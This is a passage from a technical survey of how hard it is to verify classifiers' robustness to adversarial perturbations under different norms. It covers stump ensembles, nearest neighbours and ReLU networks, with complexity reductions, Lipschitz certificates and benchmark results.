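With only one prototype per label, the classifier is linear, and the dual-norm formula gives the critical radius. Voráček and Hein use this formula to avoid solving most of the programmes. The distance from the input to the boundary between a rival prototype and any one prototype with the input's label is a lower bound on the distance to the rival's polyhedron. If the nearest point on that boundary also satisfies the polyhedron's other conditions, the bound is exact. Otherwise, the bound still rules out rivals that are too far away to affect the critical radius.

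In a test on handwritten digits with 4,000 prototypes, 400 for each digit, the verifier solved fewer than three programmes per image on average. Finding the exact critical radius was fastest under l_2 (0.49 seconds per image), slightly slower under l_1 (0.54) and slowest under l_infinity (1.3). The classifier was correct and robust on 96.2% of test images at an l_1 radius of 1, 95.6% at an l_2 radius of 0.3, and 85.8% at an l_infinity radius of 0.1.

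An exact check can also show that a classifier is much more robust than a simple bound suggests. By the triangle inequality, an input is robust up to half the difference between its distance to the nearest prototype with a different label and its distance to the nearest prototype with its own label. For an earlier classifier, this bound had certified 34.4% of test images at an l_2 radius of 1.58, but Voráček and Hein's exact check showed that 67.1% were robust.

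### Why l_0 is the hard norm for Euclidean neighbours

Under l_0, the attacker has to choose which features to change, and that one choice has to satisfy many linear conditions at once, which makes the check NP-complete. The proof uses vertex cover, the problem of choosing K nodes of a graph so that every edge touches at least one chosen node.

Give each node a feature and start from the input 0. Store one rival example with 1 in every position. For each edge, store an own-label example that is the same except for 0 at the edge's two ends. For the edge between nodes i and j, the condition for an attack simplifies to

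x_i + x_j > 1.

An attacker who sets the features in a vertex cover to 2 and leaves the rest at 0 satisfies every condition. Conversely, any successful attack must change the feature for at least one end of every edge, so the changed features form a vertex cover. So an attack that changes K features exists exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of K nodes.

For the triangle, the own-label examples are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the rival is (1, 1, 1). These are the critical radii:

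| Norm | Critical radius | Perturbation at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| l_2 | 0.87 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| l_1 | 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| l_0 | 2 | (2, 2, 0), for example |

Under l_1 the attacker can cover each edge half from one end and half from the other. Under l_0 half-changes save nothing, because every change counts the same whatever its size. That made the l_0 check easy for stumps, where the effects of the changes added up. But here, how much a change helps depends on which edges the other changes already cover.

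If the l_0 budget is small and fixed, the verifier can try every set of features and solve a linear programme for each rival example. As with trees, the exponent in the running time grows with the budget.

### Other ways to choose the neighbours

Voráček and Hein classify all nine combinations of l_1, l_2 and l_infinity for classifiers with k = 1 and features between 0 and 1.

| Distance used to choose the neighbour | l_1 perturbation | l_2 perturbation | l_infinity perturbation |
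|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| l_2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| l_infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The first row matches the pattern for stumps. Under l_infinity, the best perturbation moves each feature towards the rival example's value as far as its allowance permits, stopping if it reaches that value. Each unit of movement brings the input one unit closer to the rival in l_1 distance and at most one unit closer to any other example. The same perturbation is therefore best against all the own-label examples, so the verifier only has to test one perturbation per rival.

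Under an l_1 perturbation the knapsack problem returns, even with just two stored examples. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* by placing the rival example at a distance w_i from the input along feature i, where w_i is the weight of item i. The own-label example is slightly closer along that feature, by an amount proportional to the item's value. Raising a feature from 0 at first brings the input closer to both examples at the same rate, which doesn't affect the label. The input moves toward the rival and away from the own-label example only in the last short stretch, so each feature behaves almost like a stump.

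With the knapsack weights 5, 5 and 6 and values 5, 5 and 7, the rival is at (5, 5, 6) and the own-label example is at about (4.64, 4.64, 5.5). The label flips when the features the attacker raises have a total value of at least 8.5, half the value of all three. Within an l_1 budget of 10, the attack (5, 5, 0) succeeds because it is at distance 6 from the rival and about 6.21 from the own-label example. Raising only the third feature, to 6, gives a distance of 10 from the rival and about 9.79 from the own-label example, so the label does not change.

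The attacker could also stop partway through a short stretch, which a real stump wouldn't allow, but this doesn't make any infeasible selection feasible. If two features are partway, the attacker can shift movement from one to the other without changing the total effect, until at most one feature is partway. Finishing that last move adds less than 1 to the total, and the finished total is a whole number, so it still fits within the whole-number budget. Voráček and Hein use roots of the weights to cover l_2 perturbations, as in the proof for stumps.

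With l_infinity neighbours, the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any single feature. The attacker must move the input far enough from every own-label example, and a large enough difference in any one feature is sufficient for each example. These conditions resemble the clauses of a 3-SAT formula. With one prototype per label, there is only one such condition, and Voráček and Hein show that the check is then easy under all three perturbation norms.

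### More than one neighbour

Barceló and colleagues study counterfactual explanations, which show how little an input would have to change to get a different label. Deciding whether one exists within a given distance is the same as deciding whether an attack exists. They use the same distance for the neighbours and the perturbation, two labels and an odd k, and prove the following:

- For l_2 on real-valued features, the problem takes polynomial time for every fixed k. It is NP-complete if k is part of the input.
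- For l_1 on real-valued features, it is NP-complete for every fixed k, even with only (k + 1)/2 examples of each label.
- For Hamming distance on features that are 0 or 1, it is NP-complete for every fixed k. Hamming distance counts the features that differ, so this is the l_0 case.

The l_2 algorithm generalises the method for one neighbour. To win the vote, the attacker needs (k + 1)/2 examples with a rival label among the k nearest, and the other (k − 1)/2 can have the input's own label. The algorithm tries every choice of these two groups. For each choice, it requires every example in the rival group to be closer to the perturbed input than every own-label example outside the own-label group. These conditions are linear, so the points that satisfy them form a polyhedron, and finding the one nearest the original input is a convex quadratic programme.

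The number of programmes grows quickly with k. With 500 examples of each label, there are 500 programmes for k = 1, about 62 million for k = 3 and 2.6 trillion for k = 5. Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is W[1]-hard in k, so the exponent on the number of examples probably has to grow with k. An algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the number of examples, times some function of k, would contradict a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

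Their proof starts from the problem of finding a clique of k nodes in a graph whose nodes all have the same number of edges. Each node becomes a rival example, all equally far from the input. Examples for joined nodes are slightly closer together than examples for unjoined ones. The proof places k own-label examples at the input (and later spreads them out slightly), and the classifier uses 2k − 1 neighbours, so the attacker has to get at least as close to k rivals as to the starting point. The move needed is smallest when the k rivals are as close together as possible, which happens exactly when their nodes form a clique.

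The Hamming result shows that restricting the features can make a check harder. For lists of 0s and 1s, the squared Euclidean distance equals the Hamming distance, so both give the same nearest neighbours. With k = 1 and real-valued features, the l_2 check is a series of convex programmes whose solutions may contain fractions such as 0.5. If the attacked input must also consist of 0s and 1s, the check is NP-complete. For stump ensembles, by contrast, binary features made the l_1 and l_2 checks easy.

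Exact solvers can still handle moderate cases. In one example from Barceló and colleagues, at least 13 of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white handwritten 4 must change before a one-neighbour classifier labels it a 9. They report computing explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples, even for the NP-hard problems. They leave open whether any l_p distance with p above 2 gives a tractable problem, and whether the l_2 result for k of 3 or more extends to any number of labels.

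### The pair decides

The difficulty of a check depends on both the classifier and the norm. For each norm in the table, the check is easy (solvable in polynomial time) for some classifiers and hard for others.

| Classifier | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stump ensemble | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete | easy |
| Quadratic, convex score | NP-hard | easy | easy | easy |
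| Quadratic, concave score | easy | easy | easy | NP-hard |
| Quadratic, any score | NP-hard | NP-hard | easy | NP-hard |
| One nearest neighbour, Euclidean | NP-complete | easy | easy | easy |

The table assumes that features can take any value, and limiting them to valid ranges changes the rows for concave and general quadratic scores. If every feature must stay between −1 and 1, an l_2 ball of radius √n around 0 contains every valid input, so the l_2 check on the maximum-cut classifier becomes the same as the l_infinity check and is also NP-hard. The same happens under l_1 with a radius of n, and under l_0 with a budget of n features. The trust-region method is exact only when the ball stays inside the valid ranges; otherwise it gives a sound bound.

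## Does the norm still matter for small neural networks?

For ReLU networks, the most common kind of neural network, the exact robustness check is NP-hard under every norm, including l_0 and l_infinity. The norm still matters in some special cases, such as convex networks with few inputs, and it affects how well current verifiers work.

A ReLU network passes the features through layers of neurons. Each neuron before the last layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get z, and returns max(0, z), an operation called ReLU. The last layer returns its weighted sum unchanged, so a two-layer network has one layer of ReLU neurons followed by a weighted sum.

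### The norm only sets the radius

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* proves that the l_infinity check is coNP-complete. Its building blocks also give a short proof for the other norms, again from 3-SAT. Each variable becomes a feature, which the network first cuts off at 0 and 1. The values

2·max(0, x_i − ½) and 2·max(0, ½ − x_i)

stand for "variable i is true" and "variable i is false", and at most one of them is positive. For each clause, the network adds the three matching values and caps the sum at 1. Let N(x) be the total over all m clauses, and let the score be m − ½ − N(x).

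At the input (½, …, ½) every clause contributes 0, so the score is m − ½. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the attacker can move each feature to its value in that assignment, 0 or 1, which makes N(x) equal to m and the score −½. If no assignment satisfies the formula, then at every input at least one clause contributes 0, so the score is always at least ½.

With n features, the attacker can reach every assignment given an l_infinity radius of ½, an l_1 or l_2 radius of n/2, or an l_0 budget of n features. The larger balls contain inputs outside the range from 0 to 1, but the cut-off makes them useless to the attacker. As with deeper trees, all the numbers are small, so coarse rounding doesn't make the problem easy.

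*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* also shows how to turn an l_1 check into an l_p check for any p of at least 1, by adding layers at the front of the network that shrink the l_p ball onto the l_1 ball of the same radius. These layers go through the features in order and limit the size of each change to the part of the radius that earlier changes have not used. With a radius of 1, the perturbation (0.6, −0.8) has l_2 size 1, and the layers turn it into (0.6, −0.4), which has l_1 size 1. Perturbations already inside the l_1 ball stay the same, so the new network is robust under l_2 exactly when the old one is robust under l_1. To convert an l_infinity check, the added layers can cut each change off at ε, and the new check then uses a radius large enough to contain the whole cube.

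### Is the l_2 check harder than NP?

These reductions show that the other norms are at least as hard as l_1 and l_infinity, but they leave open whether the others are harder. A certificate that an attack exists under l_1 or l_infinity can list which neurons are active, meaning that they return a positive value. The network is linear for all inputs with that pattern, and the limits on the perturbation are also linear, so linear programming can find an attack.

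Under l_2 the limit on the perturbation is quadratic. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* notes that the proof then fails, and suggests that the problem moves from NP towards ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger.

This is too pessimistic for l_2, where the check is also coNP-complete. Once the certificate specifies which neurons are active, the inputs that match that pattern and get the other label form a polyhedron. Finding the point of this polyhedron nearest to x is a convex quadratic programme, as in the check on Euclidean nearest neighbours. The solution's coordinates are fractions with a manageable number of digits, so a computer can compare the squared distance with ε² exactly.

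For p = 3, the nearest point may have irrational coordinates, and the comparison with ε³ may need too many digits. For whole-number p above 2, the attack question is NP-hard and in ∃ℝ, but this argument does not show that it is in NP. This matters little in practice, because a verifier that accepts a tiny error in the radius can solve the convex problem for any p ≥ 1.

### Networks with few inputs

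A verifier can check a small two-layer network, such as a controller that reads two or three sensors, by dividing the input space into regions where the network is linear. Each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions. The verifier then checks each region with a linear programme for l_1 or l_infinity, or a quadratic one for l_2. The maximum number of regions rises quickly with the number of inputs. With 100 neurons, it is 5,051 for two inputs, 79 million for five, and 19 trillion for ten.

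This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of features d, but the exponent grows with d. A better algorithm would be fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that its running time is some function of d times a fixed power of the network's size N. For example, 2^d × N has this form, but N^d doesn't. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, 2^d × N is about a million and N^d is 10^30.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. It proves that deciding whether a two-layer network ever returns a positive value is W[1]-hard in d, just as the Euclidean nearest-neighbour check is W[1]-hard in the number of neighbours.

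Their proof also starts from a clique problem. The graph's nodes have k colours, and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Each colour becomes a single feature, and each node gets a whole number as its label. The network adds up two kinds of bumps, each with a height of 1:

- A node bump for each colour is positive only when that colour's feature is within ⅛ of the label of one of its nodes.
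- An edge bump for each pair of colours is positive only when the sum of their two features is within ¼ of the sum of the labels for some edge between those colours.

The labels are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. With the labels 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, a sum of 6 can only come from the nodes labelled 2 and 4. With three colours there are three node bumps and three edge bumps, so the total reaches 6 at some input if the graph has the required clique. Otherwise at least one bump is missing at every input, so the total is at most 5.

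This becomes a robustness check if we start at the input 0, where the total is 0, and use 5.5 minus the total as the score. An l_infinity radius equal to the largest label lets the attacker reach every choice of nodes. Under l_1 or l_2, k times that radius is enough. So for general networks too, having few inputs doesn't create a difference in verification cost between the norms.

Froese and colleagues also show that region-by-region enumeration is close to the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time subexponential in the number of variables. It implies that the exponent on the network's size must grow at least in proportion to d. More layers make the problem harder. It is W[2]-hard for three-layer networks, W[3]-hard for four-layer networks, and so on through classes that researchers believe get steadily harder.

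Verifying a neural network's robustness is NP-hard even with one feature if the number of layers is unlimited. With one feature, the l_p size of a perturbation δ is |δ| for every p above 0, so the choice among these norms makes no difference. Tree ensembles are easier in this respect because they can be verified in polynomial time when the number of features is fixed.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

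A verifier can avoid the exact check by finding out how steep the score can be. The l_p Lipschitz constant of a score f is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × ||x − y||_p for all inputs x and y.

A perturbation of size r can lower the score by at most L × r, so if the score at x is s, no perturbation smaller than s/L can change the label.

In a ReLU network, the score is linear in each region, so its steepness there is the dual norm of the region's weight vector. L is the largest such norm over all regions. Like Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient bound, the certificate is exact for linear classifiers. For other networks it is usually incomplete, because the steepest region may be far from x.

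Once a verifier knows L, it can certify any number of inputs with one division each. But Froese and colleagues prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in d, for two-layer networks under every p above 0, including infinity. With three layers, even approximating L within a constant factor is hard, because any such approximation would be enough to determine whether L is zero.

### Input-convex networks and zonotopes

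The norm makes a difference again if all the weights after the first layer are non-negative. The network is then input-convex, meaning that its output is a convex function of its input. Networks of this kind have uses in optimal control and other areas where convexity is known in advance. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, study the two-layer case,

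f(x) = max(0, w_1·x + b_1) + … + max(0, w_n·x + b_n).

In each region, the gradient of f is the sum of the vectors w_i of the active neurons. The Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the sum of any subset of the w_i. Some of these sums may not correspond to any region, but including them doesn't change the maximum. The constants b_i don't affect the maximum either.

If each w_i in these sums can also contribute any fraction of itself between 0 and 1, the possible totals form a zonotope, which is a sum of line segments. Its corners correspond to the regions of the network with its constants removed, and L is the distance from 0 to the farthest corner in the dual norm.

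Take three neurons with two inputs, no constants, and the weight vectors (4, 1), (3, −2) and (−1, 4). The eight possible sums are:

| Active neurons | Sum | l_infinity size | l_2 size | l_1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | (4, 1) | 4 | 4.12 | 5 |
| second | (3, −2) | 3 | 3.61 | 5 |
| third | (−1, 4) | 4 | 4.12 | 5 |
| first and second | (7, −1) | 7 | 7.07 | 8 |
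| first and third | (3, 5) | 5 | 5.83 | 8 |
| second and third | (2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| all | (6, 3) | 6 | 6.71 | 9 |

Since l_1 and l_infinity are dual norms, the Lipschitz constant is 7 under l_1, 7.07 under l_2 and 9 under l_infinity. If a classifier's score is 6.3 − f(x), the input 0 is robust up to an l_1 radius of 0.9, an l_2 radius of 0.89 and an l_infinity radius of 0.7. These radii are exact because f has no constant terms, so it grows at a steady rate along every ray from 0.

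Trying all 2^n sums takes too long for large networks. Two norms allow a shortcut:

- **Dual norm l_infinity (l_1 perturbations).** The aim is to make a single coordinate as large as possible in absolute value. For each coordinate, the verifier adds up the positive weights and the negative weights separately, and keeps the larger total in absolute value. In the example, the first coordinate gives 4 + 3 = 7 and the second gives 1 + 4 = 5, so L is 7. One pass over the weights is enough.
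- **Dual norm l_1 (l_infinity perturbations).** The l_1 size of a vector is its largest inner product with any vector of plus and minus ones. For a fixed choice of signs, the best sum includes exactly those w_i whose inner product with the signs is positive. In the example, the signs (+, +) give 5 + 1 + 3 = 9, and the other three choices give 8, 5 and 0. The verifier needs 2^d such passes.

The second method is fixed-parameter tractable. With ten inputs and 1,000 neurons, it computes about a million inner products, whereas enumerating the corners of the zonotope could take on the order of 1,000^9 steps. But with many inputs, the l_infinity constant is still NP-hard to compute, because computing it can solve the maximum cut problem. For a graph, the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all edges is a two-layer input-convex network, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). This network's l_infinity Lipschitz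 constant is twice the graph's maximum cut.

The same idea gives an exact robustness check for an input-convex network f of any depth, with or without constant (bias) terms. The attack that raises f the most lies at a corner of the ball, so the verifier evaluates f at 2d points under l_1 and at 2^d points under l_infinity. Finding the attack that lowers f the most is a convex problem and is easy under l_1, l_2 and l_infinity.

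### Why the norms in between are harder

The l_2 ball has no corners, so neither shortcut applies. Das and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in d for every fixed rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, enumerating the corners of the zonotope is essentially the best exact method.

The l_2 proof uses two input dimensions for each colour in the clique problem. In two dimensions, the l_1 and l_infinity balls have only four corners each, but a circle has as many points equally distant from its centre as the proof needs. Each node of a colour gets its own point on the circle, so two inputs can encode a choice among a thousand nodes. Some of the network's neurons penalise directions between these points, and others add a small reward for each pair of chosen nodes joined by an edge. The largest possible total of these rewards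 and penalties shows whether the graph contains the clique.

Das and colleagues extend the result to other values of p by adding one long vector to the zonotope, which moves the relevant corners close to (1, …, 1). Near that point, the function Σ|z_i|^p curves almost like a sum of squares, so the l_2 proof still works.

| Perturbation norm | Dual norm | Two-layer input-convex network | Any two-layer network |
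|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | l_infinity | polynomial | NP-hard, W[1]-hard |
| l_p, 1 < p < infinity, including l_2 | l_q | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard, W[1]-hard |
| l_infinity | l_1 | NP-hard, about 2^d passes | NP-hard, W[1]-hard |

This result answers a question posed at a learning-theory conference in 2025. Other groups independently proved the l_2 case, one of them with an automated AI pipeline. Das and colleagues also used language models for critical parts of their argument. The proofs differ in detail, which makes an undetected error in the conclusion less likely.

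The hardness applies only to computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly. For p between 1 and infinity, fixed-parameter algorithms can approximate L within any chosen percentage. If an algorithm guarantees an estimate of at least 99% of L, the verifier can divide that estimate by 0.99 and get a sound certificate that is at most about 1% too small. This works well when the number of inputs d is small, but the running time grows exponentially with d, so the method is too slow for images.

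### Which norms do practical verifiers handle best?

Exact verifiers for ReLU networks often use mixed-integer linear programming, with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, note that mixed-integer programming can give the exact critical radius under l_1, l_2 and l_infinity. In practice, it was fast enough only with presolvers, which simplify the problem before the search. The presolvers were effective only under l_infinity, so they used the exact method only for that norm, with a limit of 120 seconds per input. They used a faster, incomplete verifier for all three norms.

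The table shows results for small convolutional networks trained to resist perturbations under several norms. The lower figure in each range is the share of 1,000 test images that the network misclassified, with or without an attack, and the upper figure is the share that no verifier could certify.

| Dataset | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.4–20.8% | 6.2–10.4% | 12.4% |
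| Fashion-MNIST | 25.0–52.4% | 24.3–37.4% | 43.5–44.3% |
| German traffic signs | 49.7–51.5% | 34.3–34.6% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 56.4–63.4% | 51.9–53.6% | 63.8% |

Under l_infinity, the two figures agree on three of the four datasets, so almost no images on those three remained undecided. Under l_1, more than a quarter of the Fashion-MNIST images remained undecided.

Croce and Hein don't explain why presolving failed under the other norms, but it was probably because presolvers work with a separate interval for each variable. A presolver can fix a neuron's yes-or-no variable if it can show that the neuron's input never changes sign. Intervals describe an l_infinity ball exactly, but for handwritten digits the l_1 radius was 1 and pixels range from 0 to 1, so each pixel's interval covers its entire range and gives the presolver no information about the perturbation.

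Larger networks need bound propagation, which computes upper and lower bounds on the neurons layer by layer. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) notes that many of the highest-ranked tools in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, use this method. Bound propagation performs poorly under l_2 because the usual methods bound each neuron separately, while an l_2 budget constrains them jointly.

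Suppose a network adds up the absolute values of 100 features, all starting at 0, and the perturbation radius is 1. Under l_infinity, every feature can move by 1 at once, so the total can reach 100, and bounding each feature separately gives this exact maximum. Under l_2, any single feature can still move by 1, so bounding each one separately again gives 100. But the true maximum is 10, reached by moving every feature by 0.1. With n features, this l_2 bound can be too large by a factor of √n.

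Semidefinite programming can account for the shared budget, but it uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons. For a test network in *SDP-CROWN* with about 65,000 neurons, this matrix would have more than four billion entries. *SDP-CROWN* instead extends bound propagation with a constraint that links the neurons and requires less computation. This can tighten the bounds by a factor of up to √n.

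*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that verifiers still favour l_infinity. It finds that *SDP-CROWN* works well on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant L. On those networks, however, even a simple l_2 certificate is informative. The verifier gets an upper limit on L by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a perturbation. Tight l_2 verification of large networks without such training remained an open problem, which the paper addresses by adding constraints on the set of values that each layer can produce from an l_2 ball.

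## Which norm should a threat model use when the relevant check is the expensive one?

The threat model should use the norm that fits the attacker, even if the exact check under that norm is NP-complete. A sound but incomplete verifier for that norm can reduce the computation. So can a faster check under a different norm, as long as the ball it checks contains every perturbation the attacker can make.

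### What the attacker can do

Wang and colleagues recommend l_0 when the attacker can alter only a few features. One example is an attacker who overwrites a few pixels and can set each to any valid value.

l_infinity fits a tolerance on every reading, but usually only after rescaling, because a temperature in degrees and a pressure in pascals can't share one ε. The small neighbourhood property defined in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) therefore measures each change in standard deviations. For sensors, the manufacturer's stated tolerance could replace the standard deviation. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on neural networks that classify rows of a table, also standardises l_infinity, because equal changes to different features can take very different amounts of effort. It measures l_0 as well, and two of the earlier attacks it tested made large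 changes by at least one of the two measures.

Spammers pay for their changes in effort or money. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, give each feature i a price a_i per unit of change, so an attack costs

a_1|δ_1| + a_2|δ_2| + … + a_d|δ_d|.

This is a weighted l_1 norm. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) generalises the idea to costs in dollars, which can be added up across features of any type. The cost may also depend on the direction of the change, which no norm allows. For example, adding a harmless word to a spam message may cost almost nothing, while deleting the product's name defeats the message's purpose.

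### What a cheap check can stand in for

For p < q and d features, the sizes of a perturbation satisfy

||δ||_q ≤ ||δ||_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) × ||δ||_q.

These inequalities determine how far a certificate under one norm carries over to another. The table gives the largest radius under the other norm that a certificate at radius ε covers if we know nothing else about the classifier.

| Certificate at radius ε | Covers l_1 up to | Covers l_2 up to | Covers l_infinity up to |
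|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | ε | ε/√d | ε/d |
| l_2 | ε | ε | ε/√d |
| l_infinity | ε | ε | ε |

The dimension factors come from perturbations that change every feature equally. On a 784-pixel image, an l_1 certificate at radius 1 covers an l_2 radius of only 0.036 and an l_infinity radius of 0.0013. If the classifier ignores some features, d can be the number of features it uses. An ensemble of 20 stumps uses at most 20 features, so its factors are at most 4.5 for l_2 and 20 for l_infinity.

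An l_infinity certificate covers l_1 and l_2 at the same radius, but the l_infinity check often fails on inputs that are robust under those norms. In the three-feature example, a radius of 0.9 allows a drop of 17 under l_infinity, enough to flip the label, but a drop of only 7 under l_1, too little to flip it. The l_infinity check certifies this input only at radii below 0.5, half its l_1 critical radius of 1.

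For stump ensembles, a verifier can tighten the l_infinity check by limiting how many features the attacker can use. It sorts the distances from each feature's value to its nearest threshold and counts how many, starting with the smallest, add up to at most ε. An l_1 attack can change the score through at most that many features, so the verifier adds up only that many of the largest drops within ε. In the example at ε = 0.9, only one feature fits because each distance is 0.5, and the bound on the drop is 7, which is exact. Under l_2, the verifier compares the sum of squared distances with ε², so two features fit and the bound is 12, again exact. This method needs little computation beyond sorting, but it is often looser than the rounded budget table because it can combine the nearest thresholds with the largest drops even when they belong to different features.

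For quadratic classifiers, the norm that takes the least computation to check is l_2 rather than l_infinity. An input that is robust under l_2 is also robust under l_1 at the same radius, because the l_2 ball contains the l_1 ball. In the maximum-cut example, the l_2 check on the triangle classifier gives a critical radius of 1.53, so the input is robust under l_1 up to at least 1.53. The true l_1 critical radius is 1.87.

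Certificates under these norms carry over to l_0 only if the features have bounded ranges. Otherwise, the attacker can move a single feature beyond any finite radius. If no feature can move by more than R, then a change to K features has an l_1 size of at most KR and an l_2 size of at most √K × R. For pixels between 0 and 1, an l_1 certificate at radius 3 or an l_2 certificate at radius 1.74 therefore covers every change to three pixels. An l_infinity certificate would need a radius of 1, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other.

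An l_0 certificate for fewer than d features doesn't by itself cover an l_p ball of any positive radius, because an attacker can spread even a tiny perturbation over all d features. Whole-number features such as word counts are an exception because any change to one is at least 1. For these, an l_0 certificate for K features also covers an l_1 radius of K and an l_2 radius of √K.

### Combining l_1 and l_infinity certificates

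Two certificates together can cover more than either does alone. Suppose an input is robust up to ε_1 under l_1 and up to ε_∞ under l_infinity, and neither ball contains the other. Croce and Hein show that it is then robust under l_p up to

(ε_∞^p + (ε_1 − ε_∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

A successful attack has to leave both the l_1 ball and the l_∞ ball, so some feature must change by at least ε_∞ and the absolute changes across all features must add up to at least ε_1. The perturbation with the smallest l_p norm that meets both conditions changes one feature by ε_∞ and spreads the remaining ε_1 − ε_∞ evenly over the others.

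The formula holds for every classifier, but in high dimensions it adds little. With 784 features, ε_1 = 1 and ε_∞ = 0.1, it gives an l_2 radius of 0.105, while the l_infinity certificate alone gives 0.1.

A linear classifier gets a much larger radius from the same two certificates. If its boundary misses both balls, it also misses every line segment between them, so the guarantee extends to their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. When ε_1/ε_∞ is a whole number, the largest l_2 ball inside the hull has radius

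√(ε_1 × ε_∞),

which is 0.316 in this case. According to Croce and Hein, the hull's l_2 radius can be up to about 3.8 times the radius from the general formula with 784 features, and 5.3 times with 3,072. They extend the result to ReLU networks by also measuring how far the input is from the edge of its linear region.

The hull formula is unsound for stump ensembles. The three-feature ensemble has critical radii of 1 under l_1 and 0.5 under l_infinity. From these values, the general formula gives an l_2 radius of 0.61 and the hull formula gives 0.71, which happens to be correct for this ensemble. Another three-stump ensemble flips its label only if the first feature rises by 0.5 and the other two by 0.25 each. It has the same l_1 and l_infinity radii, but its l_2 critical radius is 0.61. The hull formula would wrongly certify it up to 0.71.

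For stumps, finding the exact l_1 certificate also takes a lot of computation. For an l_2 threat model, it is therefore usually better to use the rounded budget table for l_2 than to combine two other certificates.

### Robustness under one norm is weak evidence for another

When neither norm's perturbation ball contains the other's, a classifier can do well under one norm and fail under the other. Wang and colleagues trained 20-stump ensembles for l_infinity and found that, against an attacker who could change one feature, the verified error was 95.62% on breast cancer and 4.50% on handwritten 1s and 5s. The reported l_infinity errors at a radius of 0.3 were 10.94% and 4.09%. The breast-cancer data have about ten features, while the digit images have 784 pixels, so a single feature probably matters much more in the breast-cancer data.

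They also compared l_1 training with l_infinity training and verified both kinds of ensemble under both norms. The ensembles have 20 stumps for the breast cancer dataset and 40 for the others.

| Dataset | Radii: l_1, l_infinity | l_1 error, trained for l_infinity | l_1 error, trained for l_1 | l_infinity error, trained for l_infinity | l_infinity error, trained for l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
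| Breast cancer | 1.0, 0.3 | 99.27% | 35.77% | 10.94% | 17.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.5, 0.2 | 57.05% | 32.20% | 19.30% | 27.60% |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | 1.0, 0.3 | 17.46% | 16.23% | 3.60% | 11.59% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 1.0, 0.3 | 44.22% | 33.46% | 8.69% | 15.28% |

In every row, each training method did better under its own norm. But l_1 training was not always worthwhile. On 1s and 5s it lowered the l_1 error by 1.2 percentage points, but raised the l_infinity error by 8 points and the error on unaltered images from 1.33% to 4.49%.

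The choice of training norm made less difference when both radii were 0.3, so that the l_1 ball lay inside the l_infinity ball. The l_1 error on 1s and 5s was 3.30% with l_infinity training and 2.81% with l_1 training. Using a larger l_infinity radius to cover a realistic l_1 budget doesn't work for images, since an l_infinity radius of 1 covers every possible image.

At least one figure in a published pair must be wrong. For 2s and 6s with both radii at 0.3, the paper reports an l_1 error of 9.64% and an l_infinity error of 8.63% for the l_infinity-trained ensemble. The l_1 error can't exceed the l_infinity error, because every permitted l_1 perturbation is also a permitted l_infinity perturbation. Most of the differences in the table are much larger than this discrepancy.

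Neural networks show the same pattern. Croce and Hein attacked ordinarily trained networks under l_1 and l_infinity. On all their datasets, no successful perturbation under one norm fell inside the other norm's ball.

On German traffic signs, a network trained with a certified method for l_infinity alone had an error of at least 87.8% against an attacker who can choose any perturbation in the l_1, l_2 or l_infinity ball. A network trained for l_1 and l_infinity together had an error of at most 52.4% against the same attacker.

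The corresponding results on handwritten digits are less conclusive. For the network trained only for l_infinity, the verifiers couldn't certify any image against all three norms, but the attacks raised its error to only 4.8%. The certificates may therefore be missing more because the verifiers are weak than because the network is.

### Priced features can make an easy check hard

A more realistic threat model can take more computation to check. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on verifying tree-based classifiers, gives each feature a whole-number weight and an interval within which the attacker can change it. Any change to a feature, however small, adds its full weight to a total that can't exceed a set limit. With unlimited intervals and a weight of 1 for every feature, this is an l_0 constraint. With equal intervals and a limit high enough to let the attacker change every feature, it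 is an l_infinity constraint.

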